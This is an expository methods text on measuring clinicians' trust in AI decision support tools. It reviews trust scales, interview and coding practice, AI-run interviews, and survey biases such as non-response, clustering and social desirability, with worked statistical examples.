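Scharowski and colleagues were the first to thoroughly test Jian's scale for AI. They recruited US residents through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 1,485 of them. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the twelve items, with "AI" in place of "system", which yielded 2,970 sets of answers.

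The scale responded strongly to the failures. Average trust was 4.57 after the good chatbot and 2.00 after the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. The results for the car were similar. This is evidence of validity, since a trust scale should distinguish a working system from a broken one. However, the difference between the good and bad systems was large. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses notice that a ward score has become slightly less accurate needs a more sensitive scale, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports evidence that Jian's scale is less sensitive than others.

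The confirmatory factor analysis favoured two factors.

| Measure of fit | Criterion | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The one-factor model missed all three criteria. The two-factor model met two, though it only just met the CFI criterion, and it missed the RMSEA criterion by a wide margin. It fits clearly better than the one-factor model but does not fully explain the answers, perhaps because some items, such as "dependable" and "reliable", are nearly synonyms. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different trust scale. The RMSEA was 0.106 and fell to 0.076 once the model allowed for extra similarity between two of the items.

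Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 in Scharowski and colleagues' data, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found between ratings of words for trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust and never to reverse-score the distrust items.

Scharowski and colleagues' participants were members of the public who watched an AI for a few minutes and had nothing at stake. Nurses who have worked with a tool for a year may have better-informed or more mixed attitudes, and the researchers name medical diagnosis as a setting that still needs testing. Clinicians may also have worries that the public lacks. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) showed 292 medical students and physicians a fictitious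 tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants whose version explained its results trusted it more but also saw it as a greater threat to their professional identity, a threat that none of Jian's items covers.

### A three-item version

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the same twelve items in different situations and reached a different conclusion. In two studies with 270 participants each, people read a short story about using an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an app for medical diagnosis. In the first study, the application performed well or poorly. In the second, it acted honestly or dishonestly, for example by listing sponsored phone plans first without saying so. Trust was higher for every application when it performed well or acted honestly. Trust scores also predicted whether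 people said they would follow the system's recommendation, but McGrath and colleagues did not observe whether anyone actually did.

They also found two factors, one for trust and one for distrust, and again the better model missed the RMSEA criterion, with 0.09. In the first study, the item "I am wary of the system" was related to both factors, which makes sense because a careful nurse can be wary of a tool that she trusts. Yet McGrath and colleagues kept the single average, arguing from an alpha of 0.94 that the items measure something similar. That argument is weak, since two unrelated sets of seven and five consistent items can together reach an alpha of 0.84.

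A twelve-item scale takes too long to fill in several times a shift, so McGrath and colleagues looked for the items most strongly related to the rest of the scale and to people's intentions. They chose three, which ask whether the person is confident in the AI, finds it reliable and can trust it. The item on familiarity was by far the weakest, which makes sense because people can be very familiar with a tool they distrust.

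They then tested the short form with 362 more people, who read about an AI assistant for choosing a phone plan. About half answered the twelve-item form and the rest answered the three-item form. The two forms distinguished the good assistant from the bad one about equally well. The short form had an alpha of 0.97, which with three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so a respondent in effect answers the same question three times.

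The short form has no distrust items, so it cannot record the doubts of the first nurse in the example. Its scores are also not interchangeable with those of the full form. The poorly performing assistant averaged 3.45 on the twelve items but 2.66 on the three, although the good assistant's averages were close, at 5.05 and 5.22. A hospital that switched to the short form between two surveys could mistake the change of questionnaire for a fall in trust.

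### Single questions, home-made scales and reworded items

Most researchers use neither form. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* found that researchers used scales they had made up more often than any published scale, and that these often consisted of a single question about how much the person trusts the system. In a recent example, *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals who assess people for autism watched videos of cases and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the AI's decision in each. Two professionals had tried out the questions beforehand, but nobody had validated them.

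Respondents can answer a single question for every case, which nurses would not do with twelve items, and the researcher can then see whether trust drops for the cases the tool gets wrong. This is the specific trust that Lee and See describe, and a questionnaire at the end of the month will not detect it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because it changes as people gain experience. They set the minimum at two questions, one on whether the person trusts the tool's outputs and one on whether they would follow its advice. The second asks about intended reliance, so the two answers should be kept separate.

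The main drawback of a single question is random error. Researchers cannot compute alpha for one item, but they can roughly estimate its error from the twelve-item scale. That scale's alpha of 0.94 implies that two of its items correlate at about 0.57 on average. If answers to a single item have a standard deviation of 1.5, the random error has a standard deviation of about one point, which is too large for judging an individual nurse. In the average for 60 nurses, it shrinks to about 0.13. A single question is therefore good enough for comparing large groups, provided that everyone understands it in the same way, which these calculations do not test.

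Home-made scales with several items avoid some of the random error, but their results are hard to compare. For example, the 68% of Dutch respondents who trusted their tool's outputs cannot be compared with a figure from another hospital that worded its question differently. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* advises researchers who need a short scale to take items from a longer, validated one and cite it. Organisations that want to know about a specific problem, such as the one with the lung patients, will still have to write some of their own questions, which they can ask alongside the standard ones.

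Researchers usually compromise by rewording a validated scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications that use Jian's scale change its items, and say that researchers rarely check the scale again afterwards. Replacing "system" with "the ward score" probably does little harm, but other changes alter what people rate. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) replaces Jian and colleagues' "system" with "explanation" and lists ten items instead of twelve, including "I am familiar with the explanation". A clear explanation can accompany a wrong prediction, so trust in the explanation is weak evidence of trust in the prediction.

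Most organisations have too few users to test a reworded scale. Kopka and colleagues report a common recommendation of at least 300 participants for a confirmatory factor analysis, but a hospital may have only sixty nurses who use the tool. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that researchers with small samples share their data so that others can test the scale on the pooled answers, which works only if the studies keep the scale's original wording.

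### Whether distrust is a separate attitude

Writers on trust between people have disagreed for decades about whether distrust is simply very low trust. Jian and colleagues treated it that way. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust and distrust both help people cope with uncertainty, but in opposite ways. Someone who trusts sets aside the possible bad outcomes and goes ahead, while someone who distrusts concentrates on them and takes precautions. On Luhmann's view, a nurse could do both, following the ward score and checking the patient anyway.

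The correlation of −0.70 seems more consistent with two attitudes than with one. Random error weakens correlations, but correcting for it with the two alphas only brings the figure to about −0.77. If there were only one attitude, the corrected figure should be much closer to −1. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, the supposed trust factors of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, and the researchers merged them.

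The correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust also overstates how closely the two are related when everybody rates the same tool. Half of the answers followed a video of a failing AI, which lowered trust and raised distrust. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.47 among people who watched the same kind of video. Nurses who all use one ward score are also rating the same tool, so averaging trust and distrust into a single score probably loses more information on a ward than it did in the experiment.

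Scharowski and colleagues also found that trust and distrust were related differently to feelings. Trust correlated more strongly with positive feelings (0.41) than distrust did (−0.17), while distrust correlated more strongly with negative feelings (0.46) than trust did (−0.32). If distrust were just low trust, the two correlations in each pair should have been about equal in size.

Trust and distrust could appear as separate factors only because of how the items are worded. In Jian's scale, every distrust item is negative about the system and every trust item is positive. Some people skim or misread negative statements, and researchers have found such false second factors in usability questionnaires. People who tend to agree with any statement also score higher on both halves, which weakens the negative correlation between trust and distrust. The results on feelings could have the same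 cause, because one list of feelings was positive and the other negative. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues both acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

The newer scale by Kopka and colleagues also leaves open whether distrust is a separate attitude from trust. They tested it on 385 people in Britain who had received AI advice about symptoms, and two factors fitted the answers well (CFI = 0.98). But they had already defined trust and distrust as two factors when they asked a language model to draft the items, and their instructions to it included the distinction. A better test would add negated trust items, such as "I cannot depend on the system". These will group with the distrust items if the wording creates the second factor, and with the trust items if distrust is a separate attitude.

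A nurse may also give mixed answers because they trust the system for some patients and distrust it for others. Scharowski and colleagues describe someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, and Hoffman and colleagues think such mixtures are normal in complex work. That person could have a single attitude to each task, somewhere between distrust and trust, and would still score high on both the trust and distrust halves of a questionnaire about the chatbot as a whole. Asking the nurse separately about lung patients and other patients would show whether this explains the mixed answers.

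Organisations can report the two averages separately without waiting for an answer. Readers who believe in a single attitude can then calculate the combined score, whereas they could not work out the two averages from a combined score of 4.33.

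## Interviews with practitioners

A nurse whose questionnaire shows both high trust and high distrust can often explain why in an interview. Most interviews about decision support tools are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer asks everyone the same main questions from a written guide and adds follow-up questions, called probes, based on the answers. Researchers then transcribe the recordings, label passages with codes, and combine the codes into broader patterns called themes.

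### Choosing people and writing the guide

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) describe their sampling and recruitment in unusual detail in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. They used purposive sampling, choosing people for what they could add rather than at random, because a small random sample might contain no pharmacist or no junior doctor. They approached 31 clinicians at eight institutions, and 22 agreed to take part: eleven physicians, five nurses, three pharmacists and three allied health professionals. All had at least heard of or encountered digital decision tools. Abu Assab and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured people interested in AI.

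The interview guide had core questions on usefulness, trust, accuracy, accountability, privacy, training and the readiness of the health system. The researchers tested it on a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse outside the sample and made small changes. Interviewers adapted their follow-up questions to each person, for example asking a clinician who mentioned prescribing about dosing and drug interactions. They also asked what each opinion was based on, since people who have used a tool may give the same answer as people who have only read about one.

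Textbooks on interviewing recommend starting with concrete experiences, then asking about feelings, and leaving general reflections until last. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) uses this order in an interview guide on how university students seek help with their studies. Students described a time they needed help and got it, then a time they needed help but did not ask. The second question would suit studies of decision tools, because a usage log would not show that a nurse worried about a patient but did nothing.

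### Four kinds of question

Interviewers can learn about the invented ward's score in at least four ways.

| Method | On the ward | What it can reveal | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion question | "Do you trust the score?" | The attitude a nurse states, and her reasons | Which patients she has in mind, and what she does |
| Recalled case | "Tell me about the last patient whose score reached 7" | The order of events, other people's part in them, obstacles | What she has forgotten or reinterpreted |
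| Think-aloud session | She works through patient records with the score and says what she is thinking | What she looks at, misreads and overlooks | How she works when she is busy and alone |
| Written test case | "The score is 8 but the patient looks well. What would you do?" | How she weighs the score against conflicting information | Whether she would do the same on the ward |

Asking practitioners to recall their last case, rather than any case they like, makes it more likely that the researcher will hear about ordinary shifts. A nurse who may choose any patient will probably choose a dramatic one, such as one whose score was badly wrong.

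Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues held think-aloud sessions at a Danish online clinic for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025). Their AI model uses patients' questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments suits each patient. The treatments are for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias. Five of the clinic's nine screening psychologists worked through the records of four invented patients. They assessed each patient from the record, then ran the model and examined its explanation.

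One fictional patient was afraid of bridges and heights but had low scores on all the questionnaires. Several psychologists found him hard to assess, and were surprised when the model's explanation highlighted an answer they had missed, in which he reported a phobia. An opinion question could hardly have revealed this oversight, because people cannot report what they failed to notice.

The psychologists also mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", even though the researchers had defined them beforehand. They still read both correctly from the charts, so a questionnaire that used those words would have collected muddled answers from people who understood the tool well. One psychologist explained their growing trust by saying "I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and added that they and the model might both be wrong. The sessions show how trust grew, but agreement between a psychologist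 and a model is weak evidence that either is right.

A drawback of think-aloud sessions is that a person who has to explain every step to a researcher probably works more slowly and carefully than one with a queue of applications to screen.

Test cases are quicker, and interviewers can describe them over the telephone. For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed thirteen practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States for about an hour each. Each practitioner used, or was about to receive, one of three tools: a dashboard that raises flags according to fixed rules, an AI risk score for deciding which reports of abuse to investigate, or an AI system that writes a two-page brief on a child. Snow also described three realistic cases and asked what the practitioner would do.

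One practitioner told Snow early in the interview that the number of flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child whom the tool rated as high risk, although her own contact with the child had given no cause for concern. The practitioner said she would investigate immediately because five flags were "very significant". Snow would have recorded her as someone who makes up her own mind if the interview had included only the opinion question.

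Snow notes that the practitioner may simply have been avoiding risk, since investigating is the cautious choice in child protection. A clearer example of deference would be a practitioner who was worried about a child but closed the case because of a low score, which no one in the study did.

Another case is harder to interpret. The tool rates a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, but a week earlier the team had closed an almost identical case and the child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would treat the boy with more caution. Snow classed this as recall bias, in which a vivid memory distorts judgement, but admitted that the practitioners might have been learning from evidence. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because a practitioner who has just seen a similar child wrongly passed over has some reason to doubt a low rating.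 Researchers could test the two explanations by varying the previous week's case, for instance by telling some practitioners that the tool had rated that child as high risk, but they would need far more than thirteen participants.

### Transcripts, codes and themes

Researchers usually transcribe recordings word for word. In a study in Jordan, 17 of the 22 interviews were in Arabic, so a bilingual researcher translated the transcripts into English. For five of them, a second translator translated the English back into Arabic to check that the meaning was unchanged. The interviewers also wrote notes right after each interview on gestures and surroundings, which audio recordings don't capture.

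Suppose a nurse on the invented ward says, "It goes to 7 for him every night, it's his lungs. He was eating his supper, so I didn't ring. I wrote down that I'd been to look, in case anyone asked." A researcher might code this passage as *score too high for lung patients*, *looks at the patient first* and *documents to protect herself*. If the last two codes appear together in many interviews, the researcher might combine them into a theme, for example that nurses feel free to override the score only when they can show that they checked.

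Researchers can take their codes from a prior framework or develop them from the transcripts. Snow did both, starting with a framework of three categories taken from earlier research and theory: practitioners may ignore a tool, defer to it, or combine it with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Nine practitioners combined the tool with their judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two people are counted in two categories.

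Snow then read the transcripts without a fixed list of codes to find out what distinguished the groups. Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement mostly understood how it worked, admitted the limits of human judgement, saw the tool as useful, had some chance to influence it, and found that it tended to confirm their views. Those who ignored it tended to show the opposite pattern. Two dashboard users, who both complained that its data were out of date, illustrate the point about influence. One felt that managers ignored her complaints, and she ignored the tool. The other joined a pilot to improve the data and kept using it.

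The numbers make the groups look more reliable than they are. Five of the thirteen practitioners were not using the tool, either because managers had not made it mandatory or because it launched late, so Snow classified them by what they expected to do. Snow also judged the type of use and the conditions from the same transcripts. Even if the link is real, causation may run the other way, since people who use a tool every day have more reason to learn how it works. Snow presents the study as a source of theories for others to test, and it serves that purpose well.

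Some answers also contained factual mistakes. A few practitioners rejected an AI tool because they assumed it could not take account of written case notes, although both AI tools did. Unlike an attitude, a belief like this is something researchers can check against a tool's documentation and an organisation can correct.

Researchers still influence the codes they develop from the data. Abu Assab and colleagues say their eight themes came mainly from the interviews, but six of them (trust, accuracy, accountability, readiness, privacy and training) match topics in their interview guide, so the clinicians might not have raised all of these unprompted. The team also recognized that several members, who had a background in pharmacy, might read too much into remarks about medicines, so it reviewed those codes separately and decided not to make medication safety its own theme.

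### Agreement between coders

Two researchers may code the same passage differently. Many teams therefore have two people code some of the transcripts independently and then report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether the code *doubts the score's accuracy* applies to each. Both apply it to 20 passages, neither applies it to 60, and each applies it to 10 that the other leaves out. They agree on 80 passages, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder applies the code to 30% of the passages. If they did so at random, they would be expected to both apply it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the passages and both leave it out of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

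For a rare code, kappa can be low even if the coders nearly always agree. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, both coders apply a code to the same 2, each applies it to 4 that the other leaves out, and neither applies it to the remaining 90. They agree on 92 passages, but they would agree on about 89 by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. Guven and colleagues had two coders rate students' answers from 1 to 5. The coders' ratings for relevance were identical in 93% of cases, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.41, because almost every answer got a 5. Their ratings for specificity were identical only 53% of the time, yet the same measure was 0.63.

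Researchers disagree about whether coders should aim for agreement. Kelly and colleagues followed reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, which treats themes as the researcher's interpretation. Their two coders, a designer of decision tools and a practising psychologist, coded separately and chose not to seek consensus, because they wanted two perspectives on the same material. Abu Assab and colleagues used the same method, but their two coders discussed differences and went back to the transcripts, without calculating an agreement statistic.

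This position makes sense for interpretations. If the psychologist notices a worry about suicidal patients and the engineer notices a badly labelled chart, forcing them to agree would lose something. The position is less convincing when a study reports numbers. Abu Assab and colleagues write that 17 of 22 participants were concerned about AI confidently giving wrong answers, and readers would want to know whether another coder would also have counted 17. Snow's counts of nine, five and one raise the same question because they rest on one person's reading. Agreement also has limits, since two coders with the same training can share a misunderstanding and reach a kappa of 1.

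### How many interviews are enough

Interviewers commonly stop at saturation, when new interviews yield no new codes or themes. Abu Assab and colleagues reviewed their codes after every five interviews and kept a log of what each interview added. By the twentieth, nothing substantially new appeared. They held two more to confirm this, then stopped.

Such a rule can miss views that only a minority of staff hold. If a share p of staff hold a view and would mention it, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a view held by one in ten, the chance is 41% with five interviews, 75% with thirteen and 90% with 22. The two confirming interviews add little, because there is an 81% chance that a view that common would come up in neither. Interviewees are rarely a random sample, and researchers choose varied people partly to improve these odds.

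Saturation is hardest to establish for small subgroups. With three pharmacists, the chance of missing a view held by a quarter of all pharmacists is 42%. Abu Assab and colleagues therefore do not claim saturation for pharmacists or allied health professionals. Saturation also depends on the coding, since a researcher who uses broad codes such as *concerns about accuracy* will stop finding new ones sooner than one who records each kind of error.

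Kelly and colleagues defended their five interviews partly by citing a review of usability tests, which found that testing with five people reveals about 80% of an interface's problems. By the formula behind that figure, it holds for problems that each affect about 28% of users, and five people would often miss rarer ones. Their better argument is that the five made up more than half of the screening team.

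### Trust before and after a tool arrives

The clinicians in Jordan described their trust as conditional. A senior cardiologist wanted proof that a system worked safely for the hospital's own patients. A senior nurse would trust a system if the hospital had approved it, explaining that "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". Junior doctors were more enthusiastic, and one compared AI to a "silent supervisor". Physicians also worried about who would be liable if they followed a wrong recommendation or overrode a correct one.

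Many interviewees were discussing tools they had not used. One general practitioner had never seen AI in a clinic and said, "I do not know what I would be trusting." Abu Assab and colleagues present their findings as perceptions and expectations. The interviewees' conditions for trusting AI are useful to a hospital planning a purchase, but people do not always know in advance what will persuade them.

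In *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives* (2025), Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby studied a calculator for patients with advanced heart failure who are considering an implanted heart pump. It estimates the patient's chance of being alive after one year and after two, with and without the pump. Between 2020 and 2024, the researchers held 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators at six American centres. They held interviews about once a year during the calculator's development and about once a quarter after its launch, so they could ask about clinicians' expectations and later about their use of it. Cardiologists answered more questions on accuracy and trust, and nurses more on daily use and patients' reactions.

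At first, several cardiologists doubted the calculator. They thought its data were too limited, had no time to enter the figures, or believed it told them nothing new. A published validation study did not settle their doubts. They became more willing to use it after respected colleagues endorsed it at conferences, and after several months of use most considered its predictions accurate. This partly supports what the clinicians in Jordan predicted about themselves, but it also points to the influence of colleagues, which few people would name as a condition of their trust.

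The cardiologists' judgment of accuracy calls for caution, though, because after several months they could not yet know how many patients would survive for one or two years. They were more likely judging whether the estimates matched their own expectations, as the Danish psychologist did.

The interviews also showed that the calculator could fit poorly with how centres divided work. Most cardiologists had wanted to explain the results to patients themselves, but many lacked the time and passed the task to the nurse coordinators. At one centre a coordinator declined because she considered it outside her role, and use of the calculator there stopped. A questionnaire about the calculator's usefulness would probably have missed this, because she objected to the division of work.

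Half of the 34 clinicians gave only one interview, so evidence of individual change comes from the other 17. The sample also leaned towards supporters, because the cardiologists had agreed to champion the project at their centres and often suggested colleagues for interviews. Two of the three researchers belonged to the group that had developed the wider decision support system, so clinicians may have spoken more favourably about the calculator than they would have to an interviewer with no connection to the system.

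### Interviews conducted by AI

Because interviews are expensive, researchers have begun to use language models to conduct them. The model asks a question, reads or transcribes the reply, and writes a follow-up question. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic collected answers this way from nearly 81,000 people in 70 languages. Several recent studies have compared AI interviewers with human ones.

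Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat with either an AI or one of two human interviewers, who had some training or research experience in interviewing. Researchers wrote the main questions in advance. The AI decided whether an earlier answer had covered a question, reworded questions when necessary and wrote the probes.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
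| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text because it asked more questions, up to a limit the researchers had set. Nearly all answers in both groups were relevant. Specificity and the length of single answers did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, but with so few students, human interviewers could still have an advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity. Some students may have skipped questions because refusing a machine is less awkward, or because the AI kept probing. On the first day, the AI malfunctioned, repeating questions and once producing long irrelevant passages, and the researchers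 discarded that day's four AI interviews.

Both sides of this comparison were weak. The AI was a small open model, far behind current ones. The researchers chose it so they could run it on their own computers and keep the answers private. The human interviewers were not experts and had to type.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, compared a stronger AI interviewer with professional interviewers. The participants were American homeowners, who were asked about buying windows and doors. An AI that spoke aloud interviewed 139 of them, professionals interviewed 24, and another 154 recorded answers to fixed questions without any probes. The researchers gave the groups roughly equal budgets instead of equal numbers of participants, because a professional costs about $150 for half an hour and an AI interview costs about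 $33, including the participant's payment.

The AI's interviews covered more themes than the professionals' and explored them in about as much depth. They also identified more customer needs for the same money. But participants sounded more positive and energetic with a human, and the AI responded only to the transcribed words, so it would miss, for example, a nurse's hesitation before saying she always follows the protocol. *MimiTalk (2025)* also lists cultural and emotional subtlety as a limit of AI interviews.

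Professionals seem willing to be interviewed by an AI, at least on low-risk subjects. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) analysed 66 voice interviews with software professionals and students in Brazil, who each spent 10 to 15 minutes with a customised version of ChatGPT. About 91% felt comfortable. The most common complaints were generic questions and too little sensitivity to the answers, each from 29% of participants. Asked which interviewer they preferred, 38% leaned towards a human and 20% towards the AI. These figures exclude people who gave up halfway.

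None of these comparisons with human interviewers involved staff talking about a decision tool at work. Students and homeowners have little to lose by answering frankly, but a nurse may have to admit that she ignored an alert. In a hospital, an AI interviewer therefore seems best suited to collecting many accounts of past cases, including from night staff who can rarely meet a researcher. A skilled human interviewer is probably safer when people have something to hide or fear.

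Hospitals would also have to decide where interview answers are sent and stored. Participants in the Brazilian study used their own ChatGPT accounts, so the researchers could not control what OpenAI stored. The researchers received only summaries that the AI wrote and participants chose to submit. Without transcripts, they could not check the summaries for omissions or code what participants had said.

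## How respondents, sponsors and question wording shift the answers

Only some of the staff answer, whether a person, an AI or an online form asks the questions, and they may think differently from those who don't. Their answers also depend on who seems to want them and on how the questions are worded.

### Sixty-seven replies from 263 users

The Dutch survey by Herter and colleagues got 67 replies from 263 users, a response rate of about 25%, and 42 of the 62 people who rated the statement about trust agreed with it (68%). (Their discussion gives the number of users as 265, which makes no difference here.)

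If those 62 were a random sample from a large group of similar users, the 95% interval for a share p would be roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which gives 56% to 79%. The Wilson method, a variant that works better in small samples, gives 55% to 78%. Either interval allows for luck in who ended up in the sample and for nothing else.

Of the 263 people, 62 chose to answer an email, and 42 of those trusted the outputs. The other 201 gave no rating for trust. If none of them trusted the outputs, the share of all 263 who did was 16% (42/263). If all of them did, it was 92% (243/263). Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone cannot rule them out.

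It is more useful to calculate how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn the finding. At least 90 of the 201 nonrespondents, or 45%, would need to have trusted the outputs for a majority of all 263 users to have done so. The claim that most users trusted the tool therefore fails if trust was more than about 23 percentage points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents. That is a large gap, but it could exist because people who gave up on the tool after two attempts have little reason to answer 41 questions about it.

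The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

bias = share of people who did not answer × (result among those who answered − result among those who did not).

In the Dutch survey 76% did not answer, so every ten points of difference between respondents and non-respondents puts the published figure 7.6 points off. Readers can tell from the response rate how much such a difference would distort the result, but not whether the groups differ. Even a fairly high rate can therefore mislead, while a low one does no harm if the groups think alike.

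Many of those who did not answer may have had no opinion to give. The tool's usage log shows that only 153 of the 263 ever used it, although a doctor could also have read a result that an assistant had called up. If everyone who rated the trust statement was among those 153, the possible range for actual users narrows to 27–87%.

To reduce non-response, Herter and colleagues sent three reminders over two months. Each reply included a username, so they could also have used the log, which covers everybody, to check whether respondents had used the tool more than non-respondents. They do not report such a comparison.

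Another remedy is weighting, which gives more influence to groups that replied less often. Assistants made up 64% of the people who used the Dutch tool but only 46% of those who replied. If 80% of the doctors and 50% of the assistants trusted it, the unweighted result would be 66% trust, while the result weighted to match actual users would be 61%. Weighting assumes that the assistants who replied think like those who didn't, which is uncertain.

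The best remedy is to telephone a random sample of the people who did not reply. If 8 out of 20 of them said they trusted the Dutch tool, the estimate for all 263 users would drop from 68% to about 47%. With only 20 calls, the 47% could be off by about 16 points either way. Some people will also refuse the call, and they may be the ones with the strongest reasons for not taking part.

### Colleagues who answer alike

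Herter and colleagues also report that 30 of the 34 practices that used the software (88%) sent at least one reply. This is much higher than 25%, but a practice counts even if only one person answers. The 30 practices sent an average of 2.2 replies each.

Colleagues attend the same training, use the same computers and talk to each other about the tool, so a second reply from one practice adds less information than a reply from a new one. The design effect measures how much less:

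design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the typical number of replies per practice and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' answers. Practices with many replies count for more in m, which is about 3.1 for the Dutch survey. Herter and colleagues do not report ρ. If it was 0.3, the design effect is about 1.6, so the 62 answers carry as much information as 38 independent ones, and the interval widens from 55–78% to 52–80%.

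The problem is bigger in hospitals because wards are larger than practices. If sixty nurses on four wards of fifteen all reply and ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, so the sixty answers give as much information as 25 independent ones. A researcher can allow for this by calculating the interval from whole wards or practices instead of individuals. With four wards, though, even that interval is very uncertain, and the correction does not account for people who did not reply.

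### People missing from the list

Managers who choose participants tend to pick interested and cooperative staff, so others never get the chance to answer. This happened when cardiologists suggested colleagues for the interviews about the heart pump calculator. Most of the Dutch practices did not choose to take part, because their care groups enrolled them. Still, 56 of 64 respondents (88%) said that they embrace change in health care, which Herter and colleagues take as a possible sign that keen people replied, though perhaps few doctors would deny embracing change. Drawing names at random from the staff list prevents managers from choosing favourites, but staff can still decline.

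People who have stopped using a tool are also easy to miss. Suppose 60 nurses on the invented ward started using the score and 20 later stopped. If the hospital surveys only the 40 who logged in last month, and 30 of them trust the score, it will report 75% trust. If only 4 of the 20 who stopped trust it, the figure for all 60 is 57%. The hospital should therefore send the survey to everyone who had an account on the first day, as Herter and colleagues did by inviting users whether or not they had ever logged in. The survey will still miss nurses who have left the hospital.

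Commercial survey panel providers may not disclose how many people they invited. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 113 people took part and the researchers analysed the answers of 68 (59 nurses and 9 physicians). The panel provider did not give the number it had invited or screened out. Without that number, nobody can calculate a response rate or the range of results that would have been possible if the non-respondents had answered.

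Finally, some respondents rate a tool whose output they never saw. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Before an urgent care visit, AMIE asks patients about their symptoms in a chat and suggests possible diagnoses. The clinician then gets the transcript and a summary. Clinicians completed a survey after 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those surveys they reported not having had a chance to look at AMIE's material.

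Brodeur and colleagues left out 16 of 60 surveys because the clinician had not seen the information from the AMIE conversation. Clinicians trusted the information in 28 of the remaining 44 surveys (64%). If the researchers had not asked about exposure and those 16 clinicians had answered "neutral", the figure would have been 28 of 60 (47%). An organisation that doesn't check exposure may therefore mistake a delivery problem for distrust. It can check by adding one question or, better, by logging who opened the output.

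The check still cannot show how carefully a clinician read the summary. Clinicians who had no time to open it probably had fuller days, so the 44 surveys describe AMIE on the days when it was easiest to use. Surveys from the other 38 visits are missing, and if all 38 clinicians had read the material, trust could have been anywhere between 34% and 80% of visits. Interviews did not fill the gap, because Brodeur and colleagues interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients. That is sensible for learning about repeated use, but it leaves out most of the 77 clinicians who had agreed to take part, including anyone who looked at one summary and decided not to open another.

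### Looking good to colleagues and employers

People tend to give answers that make them look good, a tendency researchers call social desirability bias. Its direction depends on whom the respondent wants to impress. A nurse whose hospital has just spent a lot of money on a ward score may exaggerate how often she uses it, while one whose colleagues admire clinical judgement may play it down. The child protection practitioner who told Snow that flags would not guide her decision, but then treated five flags as very significant, may have wanted to seem independent.

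Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. Prompted by this discrepancy, *Underreporting of AI use* compares 338 university students' reports of their own AI use with their reports of their peers' use to try to measure underreporting, and finds a significant gap. The method assumes that people describe their peers accurately, which is doubtful. Students who use AI a lot may talk about it more, which may lead others to overestimate how common it is, and this could explain part of the gap.

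In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that staff might over-report their use of AI where employers want them to use it, and Alex Imas, one of the researchers, agrees that context matters. A hospital therefore cannot apply a correction from a study of students to nurses, because the nurses' bias may run in the opposite direction.

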